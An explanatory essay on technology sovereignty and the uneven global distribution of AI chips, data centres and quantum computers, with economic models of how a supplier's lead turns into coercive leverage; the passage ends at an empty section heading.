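# Technology sovereignty and unequal access to frontier computing

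## What is technology sovereignty, and what would a split between haves and have-nots mean?

Technology sovereignty is the ability of a state or an organisation to obtain, run and direct a technology it needs without depending on any single outsider's permission. The phrase entered European politics around 2019, at first in debates over digital technologies such as 5G phone networks, according to Social Europe's *Europe’s Quest for Technological Sovereignty*. Governments from Canada to India now use it, or close variants of it, about artificial intelligence. They are concerned with frontier computing, the most capable computing of its time: AI chips and the data centres that house them, the strongest AI models, and quantum computers. A few states and companies control most of it. The rest worry about gatekeeping, in which those in control decide who else may use the technology and on what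 conditions.

### The three technologies

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI needs, which are mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Compute is the processing power these chips supply. One Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A leading project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies install them in data centres with their own heavy power supply and cooling. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, which can supply its computers with roughly 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego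 draws.

Frontier models are AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Training builds a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, over a vast number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is running the finished model. Newer models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which uses more compute at inference, so even a country that trains no models needs its own accelerators or access to someone else's. Users of a closed model send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy.

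Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are physical systems, such as single charged atoms, that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking much of today's encryption, a large enough quantum computer would need far fewer steps than the best known methods on ordinary computers. Qubits are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over several of them and correct errors as they appear. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, a Quantinuum processor. A week later, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) described a calculation on Helios in which Nvidia hardware processed the error data while the calculation ran. A country with its own quantum computer may therefore still need imported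 accelerators.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

The standard definition comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020) defines a state or federation of states as sovereign if it can provide the technologies it considers critical for its welfare, competitiveness and ability to act. It may develop them itself or get them from abroad, provided it does so "without one-sided structural dependency". A state that depends on a single foreign source it cannot replace does not meet this definition.

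Edler and colleagues also limit the idea to critical technologies, and they ask whether a technology is critical for defence and administration, for social needs such as healthcare and energy, or for the economy. The purpose matters because a technology may have a substitute for one use but not for another. They also ask what territory a state should seek sovereignty over, and for Germany their answer is the European Union.

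Edler (2024), in *Technology Sovereignty of the EU*, found no single shared definition of the term in Europe. Narrow definitions require reliable access to a technology, while broad ones also include the capacity to produce it. DLR Projektträger's *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (2025), a German discussion paper, is closer to the broad view. Its definition includes guaranteed access at all times and control of key technologies from research to deployment. Edler defends the narrow view, arguing that Europe could be sovereign in its use of a technology it does not make if several dependable countries made it. A European industry could also lead the world and still depend on one imported component. Edler adds that a society does not fully control a technology it cannot use according to its own norms, even when supply is secure.

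The narrow view depends on predicting which suppliers will be reliable, and those predictions can be wrong. Edler's own chapter describes the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical equipment moved poorly across borders even inside the EU. Governments soon reversed this, but few would have listed their EU neighbours as a supply risk beforehand.

A worse problem with the broad view is that hardly any country could meet it. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country can control everything AI requires. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell to these countries, are donors to both institutes. But Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, drawing on a research project in Rio de Janeiro,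 likewise calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries". A definition that almost no state satisfies is no use for distinguishing exposed states from secure ones, and the narrow definition can at least be used for that.

Governments often choose a simpler measure, a law that keeps data inside the country. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that such a law does not by itself stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data. The company may also still have to obey foreign law. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence, including abroad. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, applies this to Malaysia, which hosts data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba and so exposes machines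 on its soil to both laws. In exchange, Malaysia has an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut it off.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe what the infrastructure is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out. A state can have legal sovereignty but very little operational sovereignty. A product's "sovereign" label does not show how much control a government has. Companies now sell clouds and models to governments under that label, and in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that this lets the sellers decide what the word means.

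### Where control sits, and how much of it a user gets

AI depends on a stack of layers held by different parties. Tanner and colleagues are the main source for who holds each layer below, and Epoch AI is the source for the details on chips.

| Layer | Main holders | What a holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China for processing and refining; the Democratic Republic of the Congo for cobalt; Australia and Chile for lithium | Withhold materials or raise their price |
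| Chipmaking tools | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines; Japan for other equipment | Stop a new chip factory from reaching the leading edge |
| Chips | US firms for design; TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, for manufacture; Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for memory | Refuse orders or decide who comes first in the queue |
| Data centres | Owners of sites with enough power and cooling, many of them in the United States | Decide whose work runs there |
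| Cloud operator | Large US companies; Chinese companies in China | Suspend a customer, or disclose data under home-country law |
| Models | US and Chinese developers at the frontier | Refuse users, or change the model they rely on |
| Skilled people | The United States first; also China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Israel | Attract the specialists that other countries train |

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can stop the rest. ASML is the clearest case. Chokepoints also make it hard to add sovereignty up. Singh and Sengupta treat it as a matter of degree, which is sensible, and score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning local languages and values. Their index is a weighted sum:

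S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, a country with full scores on three components and no compute would score 0.75, although it could not run its own models. The formula gives a bonus to model control when data and compute are both strong, but it never makes compute essential. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* gives a more accurate account, in which a weakness at one layer limits control at every layer above it.

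A user's position also depends on the form of access. From strongest to weakest, these are:

1. Making. The country designs and produces the technology, though usually with some foreign inputs.
2. Owning. It buys the machines and its own people run them. A seller can refuse the next order, but the installed machines keep working.
3. Hosting. A foreign company runs the machines on the country's territory.
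4. Renting. The country's users pay for time on machines elsewhere, or send requests to a closed model. The supplier can end this at any time that the contract and the law allow.
5. Downloading. Users take a copy of an open-weight model and must find the compute to run it.
6. None.

Real arrangements can fall between these categories. Under a 2024 partnership that Tanner and colleagues describe, the United Arab Emirates owns the physical infrastructure through its state-aligned company G42, but Microsoft has operational control. In practice, this is closer to hosting than to owning.

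Owned chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passes between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, so a refusal to sell new chips has little effect at first but a large one later. Downloading a model ranks low because it brings no hardware and no promise of a newer version. However, a developer cannot recall a copy that somebody has already saved, so a downloaded model is safer than a rented one if the developer withdraws permission to use it.

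### The fear of gatekeepers

Tara Roberson, a researcher at the University of Queensland, recorded the worry about a split while studying what people in Australian quantum technology thought responsible development would involve. For *Talking about responsible quantum*, Roberson (2021) interviewed 20 people over six months, for thirty minutes to an hour each. Thirteen worked in higher education, including two in defence roles, and seven worked in industry. Roberson adapted a list of core questions, including one about the risks of quantum technologies, to each person's job, then sorted the transcripts by theme and had participants review the draft analysis. More than thirty themes about risk emerged. Roberson reports nine, each raised by at least four people, including both sovereignty and unequal access.

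A defence interviewee wanted Australia to build "sovereign capability" so that it would not be "reliant on buying stuff from overseas". Others agreed that the country should keep some capability to itself but were not very certain what form this would take. An industry interviewee asked whether governments would restrict the technology for national purposes, and whether this would produce quantum "haves" and "have nots". One researcher expected such a split because many countries were not investing in quantum research. The researcher thought a few countries would end up with very developed technology, and "they will be the gatekeepers to these technologies". Everyone else would have to trust "these early players", which would leave them disadvantaged and vulnerable.

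The defence interviewee's wish and the researcher's fear are closely connected, because any capability that Australia reserves for itself is one that some other country cannot get from it. Interviewees suggested cloud access to quantum computers, which IBM already offered, as a partial remedy. Users would be renting the computers, and Roberson notes that this raises questions about disclosing data and who owns the research.

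Interviews like these are good evidence of what insiders expected and how they reasoned, but they cannot establish that any government will behave as predicted, especially when the machines, in Roberson's words, did not yet exist "in any meaningful or useful form". The forecast about gatekeepers came from one person. All 20 interviewees worked in or around the field and lived in Australian cities with quantum expertise, so nobody spoke for a country that expected to go without the technology. Eight of them brought up hype, which is a reason to be careful with any forecast that assumes the technology will be powerful. One interviewee, comparing military uses of quantum technology with autonomous weapons, thought quantum technology mostly provided capabilities "that we already have".

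Still, the reasoning deserves a test, and nothing in it is peculiar to quantum machines. It has four links:

1. Only a few states develop the technology.
2. Those states restrict who may have it.
3. Other states therefore need their permission.
4. Needing permission leaves them vulnerable.

Producer states are home to the leading developers, and dependent states get the technology mainly from abroad. The first link can hold while the second fails, because companies in producer states want foreign customers and their governments may let them sell. If one producer state restricts access, other states don't need its permission as long as they can use a rival seller or an open-weight model that is good enough for the job. Malaysia is counting on this with its two sets of data centres. Needing permission is also less dangerous when the state that grants it needs something in return. The United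 States designs most of the leading chips but relies on Taiwan to make them and on a Dutch company's tools, while China refines many of the minerals.

A lasting split would require all four links to hold, and to keep holding as the technology spreads and ages. A difference in the number of accelerators is not enough. A country with few accelerators but several willing sellers is behind, perhaps badly, but it can catch up without any one government's permission. It may also have much more say over whether it keeps its accelerators than a country that looks far better equipped but relies on a single foreign operator to run them all.

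## How unequally are AI computing power and quantum computers distributed?

Nobody has a complete count of the world's accelerators by country. According to the World Bank's *Compute* (2025), this is partly because companies guard the details of their data centres as trade secrets, governments treat them as a security matter, and countries have no common way of reporting them. Researchers therefore rely on public evidence, such as the chips that cloud companies advertise, announcements of new data centres, and customs records. Their counts consistently put the United States far ahead in advanced AI chips, but differ much more on other countries.

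### A baseline from 2023

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins produced the first map of rentable AI compute in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They studied public clouds, which rent computing to any paying customer. A cloud company divides its service into regions, each a cluster of connected data centres near a particular city, and the customer chooses which region will do the work. In October 2023, the researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every region and record which Nvidia GPUs a customer could rent there.

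They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of those regions, 101 offered GPUs, and these were in 30 countries. The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- Compute North, 17 countries: at least one region had the A100, from 2020, or the H100, the newest chip at the time. Both are suited to training. The group includes the United States, China, Japan, the UK and India, and counts Hong Kong separately.
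- Compute South, 13 countries: the only GPU was the V100, from 2017, which may be too slow for training but is adequate for inference. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland were here.
- Compute Desert, the rest of the world: none of the six companies offered GPUs.

These groups matter to the paper's argument because a government can most easily enforce its rules on machines within its borders. A Compute North government could require developers to pass an audit before they train a model in its data centres. A Compute South government could require audits of models that run locally, but would have little influence over how developers build them. A Compute Desert government has no such machines to regulate.

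China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22. But two-thirds of the Chinese regions had nothing better than the V100, and none had the H100, which American export controls kept out. Eight of the nine H100 regions were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

The biggest weakness of the census is that it records which types of chip each region has but not how many. A region with very few A100s counts the same as one with thousands. None of the ten experts interviewed for the study, who came from policy, research and the cloud companies, would or could give quantities. But they generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so the census probably understates the American lead.

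It also leaves out machines that governments own, clusters that companies keep for themselves, and every accelerator that Nvidia did not design. As a result, Finland falls in the Desert, even though Kajaani has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, falls in the Compute South. These categories describe what a customer could rent from six companies in one month of 2023, so they should not serve as a general ranking of countries.

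### On whose soil, under whose ownership, with whose chips?

Two years later, the same three researchers returned to the subject in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025). They asked how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and of those that supply the accelerators. They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported the main counts, which are shown here beside those from 2023.

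| | October 2023 census | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with accelerators | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with accelerators | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with inference chips only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with accelerators in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with accelerators in China | 27 | 22 |
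| Regions with accelerators in the EU | 9 | 27 |

(The 2023 paper prints an EU total of 11, but its country figures add up to 9.)

Some of the growth comes from the longer list of providers, and this is especially likely for the EU. The declines are more informative, because adding providers cannot lower a count. China lost five regions. In South America, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru all had GPUs in 2023, all of them V100s, but two years later only Brazil had any. Either the cloud companies had withdrawn the V100 or the researchers no longer counted it as AI hardware. Both explanations suggest that a country drops out of the count if nobody replaces its chips.

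Far fewer countries have compute sovereignty if it requires data centres on home territory that domestic companies operate. In this data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard. The data cover nine companies with roughly 70% of the global market and leave out smaller local providers, which may matter a good deal in their home markets. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so even a European company with a European data centre usually depends on an American designer and a Taiwanese factory.

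How much AI computing power the United Arab Emirates appears to have depends on what is counted. In October 2023 it had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, which put it in the Compute Desert. It now has the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists this project as operational, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, a newer generation than the H100.

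1. Is there AI compute on Emirati soil? Yes, and it is modern.
2. Who owns it? CNAS names an Abu Dhabi government department as the owner, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud. The country has formal ownership and much less of the daily control.
3. Whose chips does it use? Nvidia's, so the United States can decide whether the next order goes through.

Oracle is not one of the nine providers in the 2025 study either, so a census with that list would miss the site completely.

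A country can have a larger role in the AI supply chain through its companies than through its territory, or the reverse. The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country takes part in. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions, but only one activity takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies account for one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Switzerland could put pressure on company headquarters and Vietnam on factories, but Liu and Turobov point out that neither link proves the government has control.

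### National shares of AI compute

Measuring each country's share of the world's AI computing power addresses the main weakness of the census because it accounts for the quantity and quality of chips. The most widely repeated shares come from Epoch AI, which gathered public information on 728 clusters of accelerators and added up the performance of the 417 with usable data. As of May 2025, the United States had 74.5% of this total, China 14.1%, the EU 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%. All other countries together had 3.5%. Norway had been in the Compute Desert nineteen months earlier, a contrast that reflects the difference between the two methods as much as Norway's own computing power.

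The data are too incomplete to justify these decimal places. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset contained 10–20% of all AI compute. It had less than 4% of Google's own chips, almost none of the custom chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta designed, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI warns that any country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. An error of that size would not erase the American lead, but five points is more than the EU's entire share, so the ranking of the smaller holders is very uncertain.

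CNAS reports that the United States and China together host 90% of the compute that frontier AI requires. Its footnote leads back to the Epoch AI data, in which the two countries' shares add up to 88.6%. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and both the figure and the date match the same dataset. These publications therefore don't independently confirm the Epoch AI figures.

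Epoch AI has since tried a different method, using customs records to trace where chips go. These records give a good view because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips (mount and connect the finished silicon) in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the result, published in October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate (何, 2026), reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips if each chip counts equally. Its share of performance is lower because it relies on weaker chips.

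The newer estimate gives the two leaders about 82%, leaving 18% for the rest of the world, nearly twice the 10% implied by the 90% figure. The estimates may differ partly because one adds up known clusters and the other tracks shipments. Customs data should include many unannounced machines, so it deserves more trust on coverage alone. China's share is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

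The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a unit that allows researchers to add different chips together. The same report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The number of data centres is a popular measure but a poor guide to AI computing power, because a small building full of office servers counts the same as a gigawatt AI campus. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee each count as one, but Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest by that measure.

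Studies of national shares barely cover poor countries, so World Bank data is more useful here. The World Bank used capacity at co-location data centres, which rent space to many companies for their servers, as a stand-in for general computing. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of this capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

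The World Bank also used the TOP500, a list of the most powerful supercomputers, which covers many of the government machines missing from the cloud census. High-income countries hosted 86% of the listed systems and had 97% of their capacity. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because operators choose whether to submit their machines to the list. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which China alone had 32% of the systems, but in the World Bank's figures, China and all other countries below high income together had at most 14%. The fall may reflect less reporting by China rather than fewer computers.

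### Who can use the machines?

These shares do not show who uses the computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems in Epoch AI's dataset are available remotely, so a developer in Nairobi may train a model in Virginia. Ownership does not show who uses the computing either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks the companies that hold the world's accelerators, warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on.

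In principle, renting computing power could make its location almost irrelevant to a user. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that developers could usually send training work to American cloud regions without much loss of performance. Distance matters more for inference in products such as voice assistants, where users notice a delay. Some organisations also cannot legally send their data abroad.

Renting computing power abroad has helped richer countries much more than poor ones. In 2023 high-income countries bought an estimated 84% of American cloud exports, according to the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries bought 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries approximately none. That 2% was smaller than the lower-middle-income group's share of the world's co-location capacity. The trade figures cover all cloud computing and leave out Chinese sellers, who have gained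 ground in East Asia. Even so, they are little evidence that poor countries make up for missing data centres by renting abroad.

Price is probably part of the explanation, but no census or national share includes it. At the same dollar price, an hour on a GPU takes up far more of a research budget in Ghana than in Germany. The World Bank also names unreliable or expensive electricity, poor digital infrastructure, weak local demand and a lack of people with cloud skills. A country could buy accelerators and rise in every table above but still have few people able to use them.

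### Quantum computers

The main survey on quantum technology is *The Quantum Moment*, a 2026 report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO surveyed 590 experts in 81 countries and analysed more than 1,300 quantum science events. Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns over global quantum research inequality* states that nearly one in three researchers lacked access to quantum research facilities and more than 150 countries had no national quantum strategy. It also states that Europe and North America hosted seven times as many quantum events per country as Africa.

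According to CGTN, the figure for researchers refers to facilities at their own institution, so someone who logs in to a distant quantum computer every day could count as having no access. Remote use is common in the field, and UNESCO itself now helps researchers from developing countries use an IBM Quantum System One in the United States. "Facilities" is also broader than computers, since quantum research includes sensors and secure communication. Two-thirds of respondents named the high cost of equipment as a barrier.

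The sample averages about seven people per country, too few to compare countries. It also includes only people who already work on the subject, so countries with no quantum researchers have no one in the survey to report a lack of laboratories. The survey therefore probably understates the gap between countries.

More than 150 countries, over three-quarters of the UN's members, have no strategy, and this count does not depend on who answered a survey. But it doesn't show which countries have quantum computers, since a government can publish a strategy without funding a machine, and a university can buy one where no strategy exists. *Quantum Computing and the G-77* provides more direct evidence of capability. It identifies only three members of the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, that are developing their own quantum computers: China, India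 and Singapore. This fits the expectation among Australian researchers that a few countries would hold the technology. It does not show how useful those countries' machines are, or how easily the other members can rent time elsewhere.

### Is the gap widening?

Most measures that cover several years suggest that AI compute is becoming more concentrated at the top. The United States has received 72% of new AI compute since 2022 but received 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何, although a few very large deliveries could shift a half-year figure. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

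The number of governments with sovereign AI projects rose from 16 in 2023 to 67 countries plus the EU by mid-2026, with newcomers including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay (CNAS, 2026). These counts measure effort rather than capacity, and 40% of the countries in the index back only one project. The cloud censuses suggest that capacity has also spread somewhat, which can happen even while it is concentrated at the top. They show 24 countries hosting training chips, up from 17, though the change of providers makes the size of that increase unreliable.

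Whether a country with a small share of AI compute is falling behind also depends on what it wants to do. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country that kept exactly 1% of the total would now have 171,000 of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, up from about 52,000 a year earlier. Over the same year, a country with a steady 72% would go from 3.7 million to 12.3 million. The smaller country would be better off if it wanted to run medical or office software, because it could run far more than before. If it wanted to train a model that competes with the leader's, the leader would still have 72 times as much compute, and the absolute difference would have more than tripled.

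Growth this fast also means that an existing stock of chips protects a lead less than it might seem to. If the total grows by a factor g in a year and no chips retire, a country's new share is:

new share = (old share + (g − 1) × its share of the added compute) / g

If total compute grows by a factor of g = 3.3 a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. A country with 1% of the existing stock that obtained 5% of the additions would have 3.8% of the total after one year. The Carnegie Endowment considers the American lead fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States, while China is mobilising and Gulf states are offering energy and capital. Customs figures for early 2026 do not yet show a decline in the American lead.

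UNESCO's survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the quantum gap is growing. For AI, the formula gives most of the weight to who obtains the next year's chips, which depends on who can pay for them and whether the governments along the supply chain allow the sale.

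## When does a technological lead give its holder power over others?

A government that can block the next sale of chips has power over the buyer only if the buyer would struggle without them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, economists who study how states use trade and finance for political ends, define power as the ability to get a foreign government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do. A technological lead does not guarantee that ability. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but what it can demand of Malaysia depends on what Malaysia would lose by refusing.

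### Power comes from what the other side cannot replace

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) explains that Hirschman rejected the view that trade is politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and both gain. One side may need the trade much more than the other. Suppose a small country sells most of its crops to one large neighbour. The neighbour can buy crops elsewhere at little cost, but the small country has no other buyer ready, so a threat to end the trade puts pressure only on the small country. Hirschman advised small countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any single great power.

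In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger turn this into a comparison that a buyer makes. A leading state demands something, such as support for a trade restriction, and threatens to withhold an input if the buyer refuses. The buyer complies if:

cost of the demand ≤ value of its business with the input − value of its business without it

The right-hand side is the most the leading state can ask for. It can raise that limit by offering a better product or by making the alternatives worse. Cheap exports can do both, because they win customers and discourage other countries from building their own industry. The buyer can defend itself by improving how well it would do without the input.

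Threats to cut off access are stronger when one state controls several inputs. A country that gets its chips, cloud services and models from American companies could lose all three at once, and each would be harder to replace without the others.

### Cutting users off and watching what they do

Hirschman wrote mostly about pairs of trading partners. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look instead at a state's position in a whole network, such as the one that carries payments between banks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections, a service often becomes more useful as more people use it, and the operator of a hub learns more than its competitors. Companies build hubs to save money or dominate a market, and governments later find that they can use these hubs for coercion.

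A hub gives a state two kinds of advantage:

- The chokepoint effect: the state can cut others off from the hub or punish them for using it.
- The panopticon effect: the state can collect information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

To gain power over others from a hub, a state needs physical or legal authority over it, as well as laws and agencies that can make its operator obey. Farrell and Newman show why the second condition matters by comparing SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could both obtain its data and exclude banks from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could compel companies to hand over information, but it lacked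 the domestic institutions to force them to shut other countries out.

Renting frontier computing can expose a user to both effects, while a company that sells accelerators learns much less about how buyers use them. Legal authority can also expand quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished AI models in June 2026.

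Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who studied interdependence earlier, expected networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman reply that an established hub is very hard to displace because a challenger must persuade many users to switch at once. This is convincing for payments, but less so for AI models. A bank gains little from joining a payment network that no other bank uses, while a hospital can switch to another model whether or not other hospitals do. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Leading-edge chips have very few suppliers, but mainly because they are expensive and difficult to make, rather than because of network effects.

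### Why leverage rises faster than market share

In Clayton and colleagues' economic model, the loss to a buyer when one supplier withdraws depends on the share of the buyer's spending that went to that supplier (w) and on how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution (s). If s is 5, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price leads buyers to cut the relative quantity they buy from it by about 5 per cent.

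The standard formula for the cost P of a mixed input from several suppliers is:

P^(1 − s) = the sum, over all suppliers, of a × p^(1 − s)

Here p is a supplier's price and a is a weight for how useful its version is. Each supplier's part of the sum is proportional to its share of spending. When a supplier with share w leaves, the sum therefore shrinks to (1 − w) times its old value. Solving for P gives:

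new cost / old cost = (1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula requires s to be greater than 1. These are the results for two values of s:

| Share of spending on the lost supplier | Cost multiplier if s = 5 | Cost multiplier if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 100 |

With s = 5, losing a supplier that receives half of the spending on an input raises the input's cost by 19 per cent. The increase is 41 per cent if the supplier's share is 75 per cent, and 78 per cent if its share is 90 per cent. With s = 2, losing a supplier with a 90 per cent share makes the input ten times as expensive.

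Even a small alternative therefore removes much of a dominant supplier's leverage. Suppose s is 5 and the alternatives grow from 1 per cent of a country's spending to 10 per cent. The price rise that the dominant supplier can threaten falls from 216 per cent to 78 per cent. If the alternatives grow by another nine points, to 19 per cent, it falls only to 51 per cent. A supplier with a 10 per cent share can threaten a rise of just 3 per cent, so the newcomer does not gain the power that the leader loses. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant power's coercion if another provider has even a 10 per cent share.

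That conclusion depends on the two suppliers acting separately. If their governments cooperate, the buyer should add their shares together. Buying chips from an American company and chipmaking tools from a Dutch one gives little protection against a restriction that both governments support.

Production at home also reduces the harm from losing a foreign supplier. If a country meets half of its need itself and one foreign supplier provides 90 per cent of the rest, losing that supplier raises the overall cost by about 26 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if the country produced nothing itself. This assumes that s is still 5 among foreign suppliers and that the elasticity between home and foreign versions is half that, the ratio Clayton and colleagues use.

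All these figures are medium-run estimates, because they depend on the remaining suppliers being able to expand at unchanged prices. In the short run, losing a supplier would do more harm. A buyer that had spent 90 per cent of its budget on the lost supplier, and kept the budget the same, would need to buy ten times as much from the others as before. One small country might manage this, but if a leading state cut off many countries at once, a supplier with 10 per cent of the market could not serve them all. This is a serious objection to relying on a small alternative supplier of accelerators, which take scarce factory capacity to make.

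The right value of s for frontier computing is also uncertain. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods, based on earlier research. The values for accelerators and AI models could be quite different, and they probably vary with the task. s should be high for summarising a document, which many models can do, and much lower for work that only the best models can do.

### What limits the power

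When a leading state carries out a threat to withhold technology, its own companies lose sales. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analyst reports, and found that Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Complying reduced the firms' revenue. Such losses may particularly harm AI developers, since most have more debt relative to their income than companies in almost any other industry would tolerate, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

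Restrictions also encourage rival suppliers to emerge. The same earnings calls and reports show that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing their research and development at home. This doesn't show that they succeeded, but a customer that expects another refusal has good reason to pay for an alternative that would otherwise be too expensive. Russia invested in alternative payment systems after 2014, and Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

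Rivals can also copy the leader. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that frontier AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the related argument that more efficient methods let competitors reach frontier capabilities with far fewer resources.

The cost of matching an existing model can fall even as the cost of building a frontier model rises, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop, and the cost of reaching the same capability halves every year (a rate chosen only for illustration). Two years later, a rival could match it for $25 million, while developing a new leading model would cost between $400 million and about $1.2 billion.

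A leading state's power over a customer with fixed needs therefore fades, unless the customer still cannot get enough compute. Its power over a customer that needs the newest model can last much longer. Cyber security defenders, for example, have to find flaws before attackers with better tools do. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best closed models managed on an average of 20 flaws. Its overall score on the benchmark was 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from those models than the testers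 did.

### Why promises of access are hard to believe

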